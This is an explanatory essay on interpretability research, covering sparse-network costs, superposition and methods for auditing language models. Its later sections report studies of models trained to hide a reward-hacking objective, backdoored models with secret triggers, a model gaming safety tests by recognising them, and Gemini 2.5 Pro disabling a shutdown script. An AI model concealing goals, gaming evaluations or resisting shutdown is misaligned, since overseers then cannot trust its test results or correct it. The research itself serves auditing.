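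The chip's slower circuits can handle weights individually and skip the zeros. They do about one-sixteenth as many operations per second as the Tensor Cores, so in principle they should be faster whenever fewer than 6% of the weights are nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues report an advantage when fewer than 1% are nonzero. For the matrix above, skipping the zeros could be up to 60 times faster than dense code. But a small dense layer with 16,800 weights could run about 16 times faster than that, because it can use the Tensor Cores.

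Tensor Cores can also skip some zeros themselves if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This at most doubles their speed, and Gao and colleagues generally got a smaller speedup. The researchers don't expect a purpose-built chip to close the gap either, because it would need extra wiring to send any weight to any arithmetic circuit, which would leave less room for the circuits.

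Training is even harder to speed up. Each step involves three matrix products of about the same size: one computes the layer's output, one carries the error back through the layer, and one calculates how each weight should change. Sparse weights reduce the computation needed for the first two, but the third multiplies two dense matrices to produce a gradient for all 16.8 million possible connections. The optimiser uses this gradient to determine whether to replace one connection with another. So even if the first two products took no time, training would be at most three times as fast.

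The optimiser also stores two running averages for every possible connection. When Gao and colleagues kept these averages only for the most important weights, training got noticeably worse. Because their networks start out dense, early training gains little from sparsity.

### A hundred to a thousand times the compute

Gao and colleagues roughly estimate that, with their current methods, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as dense models of comparable ability. If training a dense model cost $1 million, training its sparse counterpart would cost $100 million to $1 billion, and each answer would cost more by a similar factor.

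The models that Drori trained on short stories show how such large factors arise. The approximate totals in the last column are the number of nonzero weights multiplied by the sparsity.

| Width of residual stream | Share of weights that are nonzero | Nonzero weights | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | all (dense) | 1.4 million | 1.4 million |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million | 32 million |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million | 260 million |
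| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million | 450 million |

The widest model has fewer nonzero weights than the dense one but about 320 times as many weights in total, and dense code has to process nearly all of them. Drori didn't match the models on ability, so this ratio doesn't measure how many extra weights readability requires.

Better methods could make readable networks more efficient. Many neurons stop working during Gao and colleagues' training, which wastes compute, and the researchers suspect that their optimiser doesn't search efficiently for the best connections. Drori's code trains about three times as fast as the code OpenAI released. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, Drori's design, a sparse core with a dense output matrix, also loses less capability than a fully sparse one. These gains are useful but small compared with the 100- to 1,000-fold gap in compute.

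### Capability against circuit size

Gao and colleagues examined what the extra compute achieves by plotting each model's loss at predicting code against the average size of its circuits. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. A wider network has more places to put its connections, and each neuron has fewer of them on average.

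These models also need so much compute because their layers are wide. Doubling a layer's width gives its matrix four times as many entries, so code for dense matrices does four times as much arithmetic even if the number of nonzero weights stays the same. Training for longer improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger, so it doesn't remove the need for width.

The curve also covers only small models, because Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their stated goal is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights. Nobody knows how many nonzero weights such a model would need, but even 1% of GPT-3's total would be 1.75 billion.

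The capability measurements are more reliable than the readability measurements, because readability was measured by circuit size, and the circuits came from the pruning method that Drori found could give misleading results. Drori recommends repeating the comparison with a more faithful method.

### What density buys

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation of why dense networks are so efficient. They used a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model in which some features are more common than others, and added a setting that controls how much the features overlap. With little overlap, a network of width m stores roughly the m most common features and ignores the rest. Its loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the features it ignores:

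L ∝ Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₘ₎ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the frequency of the i-th most common feature. With strong overlap, the network stores every feature, and the loss comes mainly from interference, which falls as 1/m for the geometric reason given earlier.

When features are as unevenly distributed as words, widening a network reduces its loss substantially less if the features don't overlap. Liu and colleagues found that the frequency of tokens falls roughly as 1 divided by their rank. For 50,000 features with this distribution, the loss without overlap is proportional to ln(50,000/m), where m is the network's width. Widening the network from 4,096 to 8,192 dimensions therefore cuts the loss by about 28% without overlap, compared with half with strong overlap. In the toy models, networks with more overlap also had a lower loss at the same width.

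A network would need 50,000 dimensions to store all these features without overlap. That is about 12 times 4,096, so each square matrix would have about 150 times as many entries.

Liu and colleagues' fit to real language models, described earlier, is close to the predicted 1/m. They inferred a similar exponent, 0.88 ± 0.06, from published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models. In those models, doubling the width comes with about 5.7 times as many parameters and cuts the size-dependent part of the loss by a little under half.

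The match doesn't prove that superposition is the cause. Liu and colleagues mention another toy model that also predicts a loss of 1/m, because its parameters do the same task independently and their errors average out. They think that model applies mainly to networks with excess capacity. Their own toy model leaves out the transformer's layers, and they expect processing in those layers to matter more above about 70 billion parameters, where developers have tended to make models deeper.

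If Liu and colleagues are right, however, efficiency conflicts with readability. They suggest encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones, whereas advocates of sparse wiring want to reduce superposition to make networks easier to read.

Korznikov and colleagues observed this kind of compression directly when they trained a small dense layer to imitate a layer of their sparsely active model. Each neuron in the dense layer combined the roles of about 150 neurons from the sparse one.

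### Bridges to an existing dense model

One way to avoid running an expensive sparse model is to use it only to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with "bridges" before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder fᵢ, which translates the dense model's activations dᵢ into the sparse model's activations sᵢ, and a decoder gᵢ, which translates them back. One part of the training loss rewards accurate translation in both directions:

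L = Σᵢ [NMSE(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)]

where NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target. Two further terms test whether the models can take over from each other. The program runs one model up to a bridge, translates its activations, and finishes the computation with the other. The result should match the dense model's original prediction. Two four-layer models have eight attention and MLP layers each, which gives 2⁸ = 256 ways to mix them. Gao and colleagues trained only on mixtures with a single switch.

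The researchers tried the bridges on two tasks. For each task, they chose one channel of the sparse model that seemed to represent a relevant property and calculated how its activation would differ if that property changed. They then used the bridge to turn that difference into a change in the dense model's activations.

The first channel distinguished single from double quotation marks. The prompt contained a string that opened with a double mark, and the researchers changed the channel's activation to resemble its value for a single-quoted string. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

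The second task used the Python lines "while True", which needs a colon, and "return True", which needs a new line. The channel was strongly negative on lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except", all of which end in a colon. Changing the channel's activation on a "return True" line to resemble its activation on a "while True" line made the dense model more likely to produce a colon, though the effect was weaker than for quotation marks.

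These tests show that a property identified in the sparse model can be used to change the dense model's behaviour, but not that both models compute the property in the same way. A researcher could also find a steering direction without a sparse model, by subtracting the dense model's activations on one of the two prompts from its activations on the other. Bridges would have a clearer advantage if researchers could use them to predict a mistake in the dense model that this simpler method would miss.

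With bridges, the dense model can go on serving users, which avoids the extra compute needed to run a sparse model, but someone still has to train a sparse model that can match the dense one. Drori also trained bridges, but none of the reported results used them.

Gao and colleagues propose reducing the compute needed for training by explaining the dense model in only one narrow area, such as deception or refusals. A smaller sparse model might be enough to cover only that area. They haven't tested the idea, and the area may be hard to isolate. For example, deceiving someone about tax law requires using knowledge of tax law, so a sparse model trained on examples of deception might need much of the dense model's knowledge.

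Another option is to make only part of an existing model sparse. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes further training that makes each token attend to fewer others while preserving the model's performance. In a small model that adds two-digit numbers, this produced a simpler circuit that gave the same answers. The method avoids training a new model, but it doesn't make the connections of MLP neurons sparse.

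### Mixtures of experts

Mixture-of-experts models save compute by skipping most of their experts, and Tensor Cores can still process the chosen ones in blocks because each expert is dense. Developers already use this design to save money, so any improvement in readability would add no cost.

Some evidence suggests that mixture-of-experts networks are easier to interpret than dense ones. In toy networks, *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found less superposition than in dense networks with the same number of parameters, whether counting all parameters or only those in use. This gives some support to the prediction that skipping computation reduces superposition. In language models, *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons inside experts were less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and proposed interpreting each whole expert as a unit. However, as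 noted earlier, some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may come from the router.

The router can also mix concepts in a new way, by sending unrelated subjects to the same expert. *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that this grouping is useful because subjects that rarely occur together interfere little. For example, an expert might handle both medieval law and knitting patterns. Each of its neurons could then have a single role even though the expert as a whole had several. Using a very large number of experts may make routing easier to understand, but *RouterInterp* notes that this takes more experts than is efficient.

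Gao and colleagues would like to combine the two approaches by giving each expert sparse weights. They expect that a network that skips most experts could have more nonzero weights in total without returning to superposition. Combining the approaches would bring back the hardware problem inside each expert, but the weights might not need to be as sparse.

### Limiting activity instead of connections

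Limiting how many neurons are active is much cheaper than limiting their connections. An early attempt was the softmax linear unit, an activation function that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. It multiplies each neuron's total by that neuron's softmax share of the layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

If four neurons have totals of 4, 1, 1 and 1, the function converts them to activations of about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. If all four totals are 4, each activation is only 1. The function favours a few strong neurons over many moderate ones. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe it as increasing the share of neurons that respond to one recognisable concept without making the model worse at predicting text. However, Korznikov and colleagues point out that weakening activations can hide a neuron's responses to other concepts without removing them.

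Their own model sets all but the eight strongest neurons in each layer to exactly zero. To measure the cost, they trained 35 small models with different widths and limits on activity. The loss roughly followed

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by the width of the residual stream, and K is the number allowed to be active. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer about 2.3 times as wide compensates for it.

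The full increase in computation is larger, because a limit of 64 active neurons is already strict. The dense model that predicted text equally well had 1,024 neurons per layer, compared with 8,192 in the sparse one. The sparse model has to calculate all 8,192 totals to find the strongest eight, but could then skip nearly all the multiplication by W_out. With code that skipped it efficiently, the sparse model's MLP layers would need about four times as much arithmetic as the dense model's. Even without such code, they would need eight times as much, far below 100 to 1,000 times.

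The extra width alone didn't make the neurons readable. In a dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer, written descriptions predicted with 67% accuracy whether a neuron would be active, compared with 87% in the sparse model. But these models have only five layers and were trained on simple children's stories, so the resources needed to make a large model readable could be quite different.

Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, provide evidence from models with billions of parameters, though their aim was speed. They used ReLU neurons and added a penalty on activation size to the training loss. More than 99% of activations could then be zero with little effect on performance. They also wrote code that records the nonzero activations as the chip calculates each block, which avoids a separate pass to find them.

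Very sparse activity made running these models up to 20.5% faster and training them 21.9% faster. A gated MLP layer has three matrices, and the chip has to process the first in full to determine which neurons are active. If MLP layers account for 80% of a model's arithmetic, skipping nearly all the work in the other two matrices would remove about half of the total and ideally double the speed. Much of that potential gain is lost to overheads and irregular memory access. Cetin and colleagues didn't test whether sparse activity also made the neurons easier to understand, which would be a natural next experiment.

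### Whether the price is necessary

On the readable-neuron view, researchers may not need specially built networks. Cammarata points to the retrained InceptionV1, where better engineering made neurons readable without a larger network. Cammarata would rather use compute for AI agents that run experiments on existing networks. Measurements by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap suggest this approach could work for many neurons in ordinary language models.

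Korznikov and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, because descriptions of neurons in their matching dense model did little better than guessing. But that model was tiny, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote and tested the descriptions. If AI agents experimented on these neurons, as Tigges and colleagues had agents do on theirs, the results would show how much of the conflict comes from the networks and how much from the quality of the descriptions.

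Cammarata's argument is stronger against spending extra compute on readable neurons than against spending it on fewer connections. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reproduce most of an ordinary dense model's verb agreement, and labelling every neuron correctly would not reduce that number. Weight-sparse training reduces it more directly, but so far also takes far more compute.

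## What auditors can conclude, and what would justify trust

An auditor examining a model before release usually has to work with the dense network as it is. The auditor may use its internals to claim that a concept is active, for example that the model is representing a conversation as a test. A more ambitious claim is that a mechanism is absent, such as one that would make the model sabotage its owner's code. If the developer has tried to delete dangerous knowledge, the auditor may also have to judge whether the capability is gone.

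An auditor can show that a concept is active with one reliable observation, but showing that a mechanism is absent requires ruling out every group of units that could implement it, on every input that could trigger it. Showing that a capability is gone also requires ruling out easy ways to restore it. Absence is much harder to show in both cases when the computation is spread across many units.

### Twenty neurons and a threshold

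Suppose twenty neurons each add 0.1 to a total, and a harmful behaviour occurs whenever the total is more than 1.0. With all twenty working, the total is 2.0. An auditor who ablates them one at a time gets a total of 1.9 each time, and the behaviour continues, so none of the twenty looks like a cause. The behaviour stops only when at least ten are ablated together, which brings the total down to 1.0 or less.

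Ablating random groups doesn't help. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so the chance that ten picked at random all belong to the twenty is about one in 10⁴⁵. Measuring the total works much better than checking whether the behaviour occurs, because ablating any one of the twenty then visibly lowers the total by 0.1. Even this can fail if the network compensates for the missing neuron, which researchers call self-repair. If the other nineteen each contributed 0.005 more, the total would fall only from 2.0 to 1.995, and the auditor might dismiss the change as noise.

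Suppose the developer switches off ten of the neurons. The model passes a behavioural test, but restoring any one of the ten brings the behaviour back, and so does a prompt that adds 0.1 another way. Further training could instead leave all twenty neurons intact and create a new one that subtracts 1.0. The model would pass the same test but fail on any input that didn't activate the new neuron.

Detecting an active concept can be easier when many neurons carry it. Suppose twenty neurons each have an activation of 0.1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. An auditor who reads one neuron and sets the threshold at 0.05 will be wrong about 31% of the time. Averaging all twenty reduces the error to about 1.3%, if the noise is independent across neurons. However, this shows only that the information is present, and the auditor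 would still have to intervene on the neurons to find out whether the model uses it.

Real networks are less uniform than this, but facts in them also usually depend on many neurons, as Shone and Dunlap found.

### A search for a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors can find an objective that someone has deliberately hidden. When chatbots are trained, a reward model scores their answers in imitation of human judges. The Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it had learned would score highly with reward models, even when users would not want it.

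Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors. The model also exploited the other five, and sometimes new errors described only in a prompt. This is good evidence that it had acquired a general objective and not just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it to conceal the objective, including under hostile questioning.

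Four teams who knew nothing about this training then had about three days to investigate. The plan was to let them explore freely and then ask them to explain one odd behaviour, the model's habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to trace the habit to the supposed errors of reward models and identify more than 90% of them. Three teams received the model's weights and a large sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send prompts to the model. About 450 of the 4.5 million texts in the main part of the sample were the invented documents.

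| Team | Access | How the team found the documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | A latent that responds to reward-model errors | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Odd behaviours, prefilled answers, then a similar latent | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers, then a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | Did not find them | more than 70 |

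The fastest solution took one researcher 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the latents most active at its full stop. A latent that responded to documents about reward-model errors was nearly 200 places down the list. It ranked much higher at the word "behaviors", so choosing the full stop slowed even the fastest search.

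Team 3 prefilled the model's replies, which means they wrote the beginning and let the model continue. They began with a supposedly private note about what the model should remember not to mention. Some of the hundreds of continuations referred to reward models and to an Oxford study, which gave the team words to search for in the data. The team also found the documents through a fictional name that recurred in them, but Marks and colleagues think the team would have found them anyway from the prefilled replies.

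Team 3 had the model's weights but never used them, so the game doesn't show that auditors need to look inside a model. Access to the training data made a clearer difference. Even that comparison is imperfect, because team 4's researchers came from outside Anthropic and the teams differed in size and experience.

Marks and colleagues later found a simpler substitute for team 1's 90-minute solution. They used the same sentence as the query in a search by meaning, with a small, separate model to compare texts, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. Since this search didn't use the audited model, team 1's success doesn't prove that the sparse autoencoder revealed knowledge hidden in that model.

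The autoencoder did better in other cases. When the researchers started from an example of the odd behaviour, such as a recipe with unexpected chocolate in it, the text search usually failed, but the relevant latent was often still among the most active. They also looked at the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a conversation. Only 83 of a million latents were active on more than 90% of these markers, few enough that an auditor could read their descriptions in an afternoon, and two of them concerned reward-model errors. But the researchers already knew the answer when they tried this, and they say more blind games are needed to establish how much interpretability helps in practice.

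The game tested whether auditors could find something that was there. It included no clean model, so it can't show how often the teams would have raised a false alarm. It was also unusually favourable to teams with access to the data, because the training documents described the errors explicitly. An objective that emerged gradually from ordinary training might not be described in any training document.

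### Audits without incriminating documents

Later work has made such tests easier to repeat. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a public copy of the model with the planted objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties, that the models do not disclose when asked. With this many models, researchers can estimate how often an audit misses a hidden behaviour. But even an auditor who found the hidden behaviour in all 56 could be 95% confident only that the miss rate was below about 5%, and only for models similar to those in the benchmark.

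Other tools don't depend on finding the right document. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Auditing agents that used these descriptions did better on a benchmark than agents with other tools, and could succeed without access to the training data. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

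That is a claim that a concept is active, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported it with independent methods. Such support was necessary because training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, even if the description is false. A forum essay, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that the describing model can invent the thoughts an auditor is looking for, and that nobody can trace a description back to a specific part of the activation.

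### Neurons as an auditing tool

A model's own neurons avoid some of these problems, because nobody has to train them to describe anything. In their second study, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons in openly available models using the passages that activate them, automated descriptions and the words their output vectors make more likely. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

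As with sparse autoencoders, the main reason to use neurons is therefore to look for dangers that nobody has labelled yet. Shone and Dunlap tested this use by having an AI auditor examine finetuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study, 58 of the 68 models had a hidden behaviour and the other ten were clean controls. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools.

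| Tools | Correct verdicts on the 58 models |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the main directions that finetuning had changed | 61% |
| Outputs and steering, plus neuron readings | 75% |

Internal access raised the score by 35 percentage points, but 21 of those came from steering, which doesn't require interpreting neurons. Neuron readings added the other 14.

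Auditors can miss a behaviour if they look only at a model's outputs. One model in the test would bring up Israeli food only when the date was 2027, and none of the auditor's prompts mentioned that year. The behaviour never appeared, but the auditor still identified it in all three attempts when it had neuron readings. Finetuning seems to reuse neurons that already had recognisable roles, so a change in neurons related to food or dates can reveal the behaviour before it appears in an output.

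A clean report from such an auditor is useful, but it falls well short of showing that a mechanism is absent. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and the auditor detects 75% of such models and never raises a false alarm. Out of every 1,000 models, 925 would get a clean report, and 25 of those would have a hidden behaviour. A clean report would therefore lower the probability of a hidden behaviour from 10% to 2.7%. The reduction would be smaller if the auditor sometimes raised false alarms.

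The method also compares each neuron with the same neuron in the model before finetuning. This works well when a behaviour arises during finetuning, but it might show no difference if the base model already had the behaviour.

Tests of whether models have really lost a capability have had discouraging results. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, a process called unlearning. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, much like the extra neuron that subtracts 1.0 in the example above. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a similar problem in models' answers. Models that seemed to have forgotten something on standard tests could reveal it when researchers changed the questions or used strategic prompts.

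Hiding knowledge can still reduce harm, since most users won't try to recover it. But before certifying that the knowledge is gone, an auditor needs to try to recover it by rewording questions, retraining the model briefly and restoring the neurons that unlearning changed. If these attempts fail, that shows only that those methods didn't work.

### How much explanation trust requires

Researchers disagree about whether auditors should aim for a more complete explanation. As testingthewaters recalls, Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2021 that reverse engineering whole networks would help explain current safety problems and even anticipate those of powerful future models. Cammarata has become more hopeful about that goal.

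Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on full reverse engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team explains it was disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them largely by how accurately they reconstructed activations. The team came to think it had learned little from this measure, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a given improvement would let researchers do.

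The team now prefers to choose a concrete task that stands in for a larger safety problem, try the simplest methods first and judge them by their results. Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Researchers derived a direction for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

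The researchers understood only a small part of the model, but that was enough to show that the 0% was misleading, though not to establish the true rate. The intervention only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, so the rate without any recognition might be higher than 8%. Subtracting the direction may also have had side effects that caused some of the misbehaviour, a problem the DeepMind team acknowledges in such experiments.

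Some audits may not need internal evidence. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, the DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and found apparent confusion about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. After the team stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Changing the prompt tested the explanation directly and took far less work than tracing a circuit.

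The team gives several reasons why complete reverse engineering seems out of reach, including superposition, especially across layers, the persistent errors of learned dictionaries, and self-repair, which makes ablations hard to interpret. Modern models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools over many steps, so a full explanation would have to cover much more than the prediction of one token. There is no sign that models designed to be interpretable will become cheap enough to compete with leading ones. If Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition is a smaller obstacle than the team thought, but readable neurons would not solve the problems of self-repair or long interactions.

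Neel Nanda, who leads the team, has taken a stronger position in public. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, says Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

Critics worry that the pragmatic approach will discourage open-ended research. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher argued that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the practical value of their theories. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that interpretability methods have to compete with simpler ones that aren't meant to explain anything, so researchers will keep whichever methods score well on the task, whether or not they produce any understanding.

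The DeepMind team accepts that part of the field should pursue basic science, and says that tasks don't have to be narrow. Finding a hidden objective, as in the game Marks and colleagues ran, tests understanding, and so does predicting what an intervention will do before trying it. The team also warns against relying too heavily on any one task. For example, a lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could pass its tests and still miss strategic deception.

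How much explanation an auditor needs depends on the claim. The pragmatic approach works well for showing that a concept is active or that a reassuring test result is wrong, because one good counterexample is enough. It works less well for showing that a concept is absent, because that depends most on the untested parts of the network. A complete and faithful explanation would cover those parts, but nobody has one for a large model, and a circuit that seems complete may be unfaithful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

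Auditors can report how often their audit procedure missed behaviours that others had planted in test models, and they can make falsifiable predictions about the model they are auditing. A low miss rate and a record of correct predictions would justify some trust without a full explanation, but only for models and behaviours similar to those tested.

### Ordinary text and unusual inputs

It should also extend only to similar inputs. In response to Goodfire's work on readable neurons, testingthewaters objected that an explanation proves its worth by predicting behaviour in new situations, so it matters a great deal which texts the researchers used. Safety failures often involve text that is rare in ordinary collections. The post suggests testing the explanations on several kinds:

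- patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt, such as observations from a randomly generated environment;
- gibberish and "glitch" tokens, which can make models behave strangely;
- system prompts and the documents that developers use to shape a model's character;
- malicious prompts, including those designed to get around a model's safeguards.

An auditor can miss a neuron's second role simply because the text that triggers it is rare. If that text appears once in every 100 billion tokens, a sample of 10 billion tokens has only about a 10% chance of containing it, but a user who knows the trigger can type it at any time.

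Superposition is another reason for concern, because interference should be worst when features combine in unusual ways. Clashes in the pentagon network barely change its average error because they are rare, but someone who deliberately combines two clashing features gets a false reading every time. An average over ordinary text, such as the small rise in loss after removing weak neuron activations, gives very little evidence about such cases.

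The DeepMind team found that classifiers built from sparse-autoencoder latents generally held up no better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar data. The team had expected them to do better, roughly because an explanation people can understand seemed likely to be more robust. However, the model with the 2027 trigger shows that internal evidence can sometimes reveal a behaviour before an auditor finds the input that causes it. Whether neuron descriptions remain accurate on unusual inputs therefore needs to be measured. Tigges and colleagues' tests could be repeated on each kind of text in the list, with a control judge that sees only the prompt. If the descriptions don't improve on that judge's predictions, they add nothing to reading the prompt.

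### What the rules require

Legal rules on audits and explanations require much less than this. The EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions made with high-risk AI systems. These explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An organisation can describe both without tracing anything through a network's neurons. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires evaluations that include adversarial testing, but it does not specifically require evidence from activations or weights.

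The Illinois law SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors under a voluntary accord with the White House. An obligation to hire an auditor does not by itself give the auditor access to the model's internals, since an audit can consist of checking documents, company procedures and behavioural test results.
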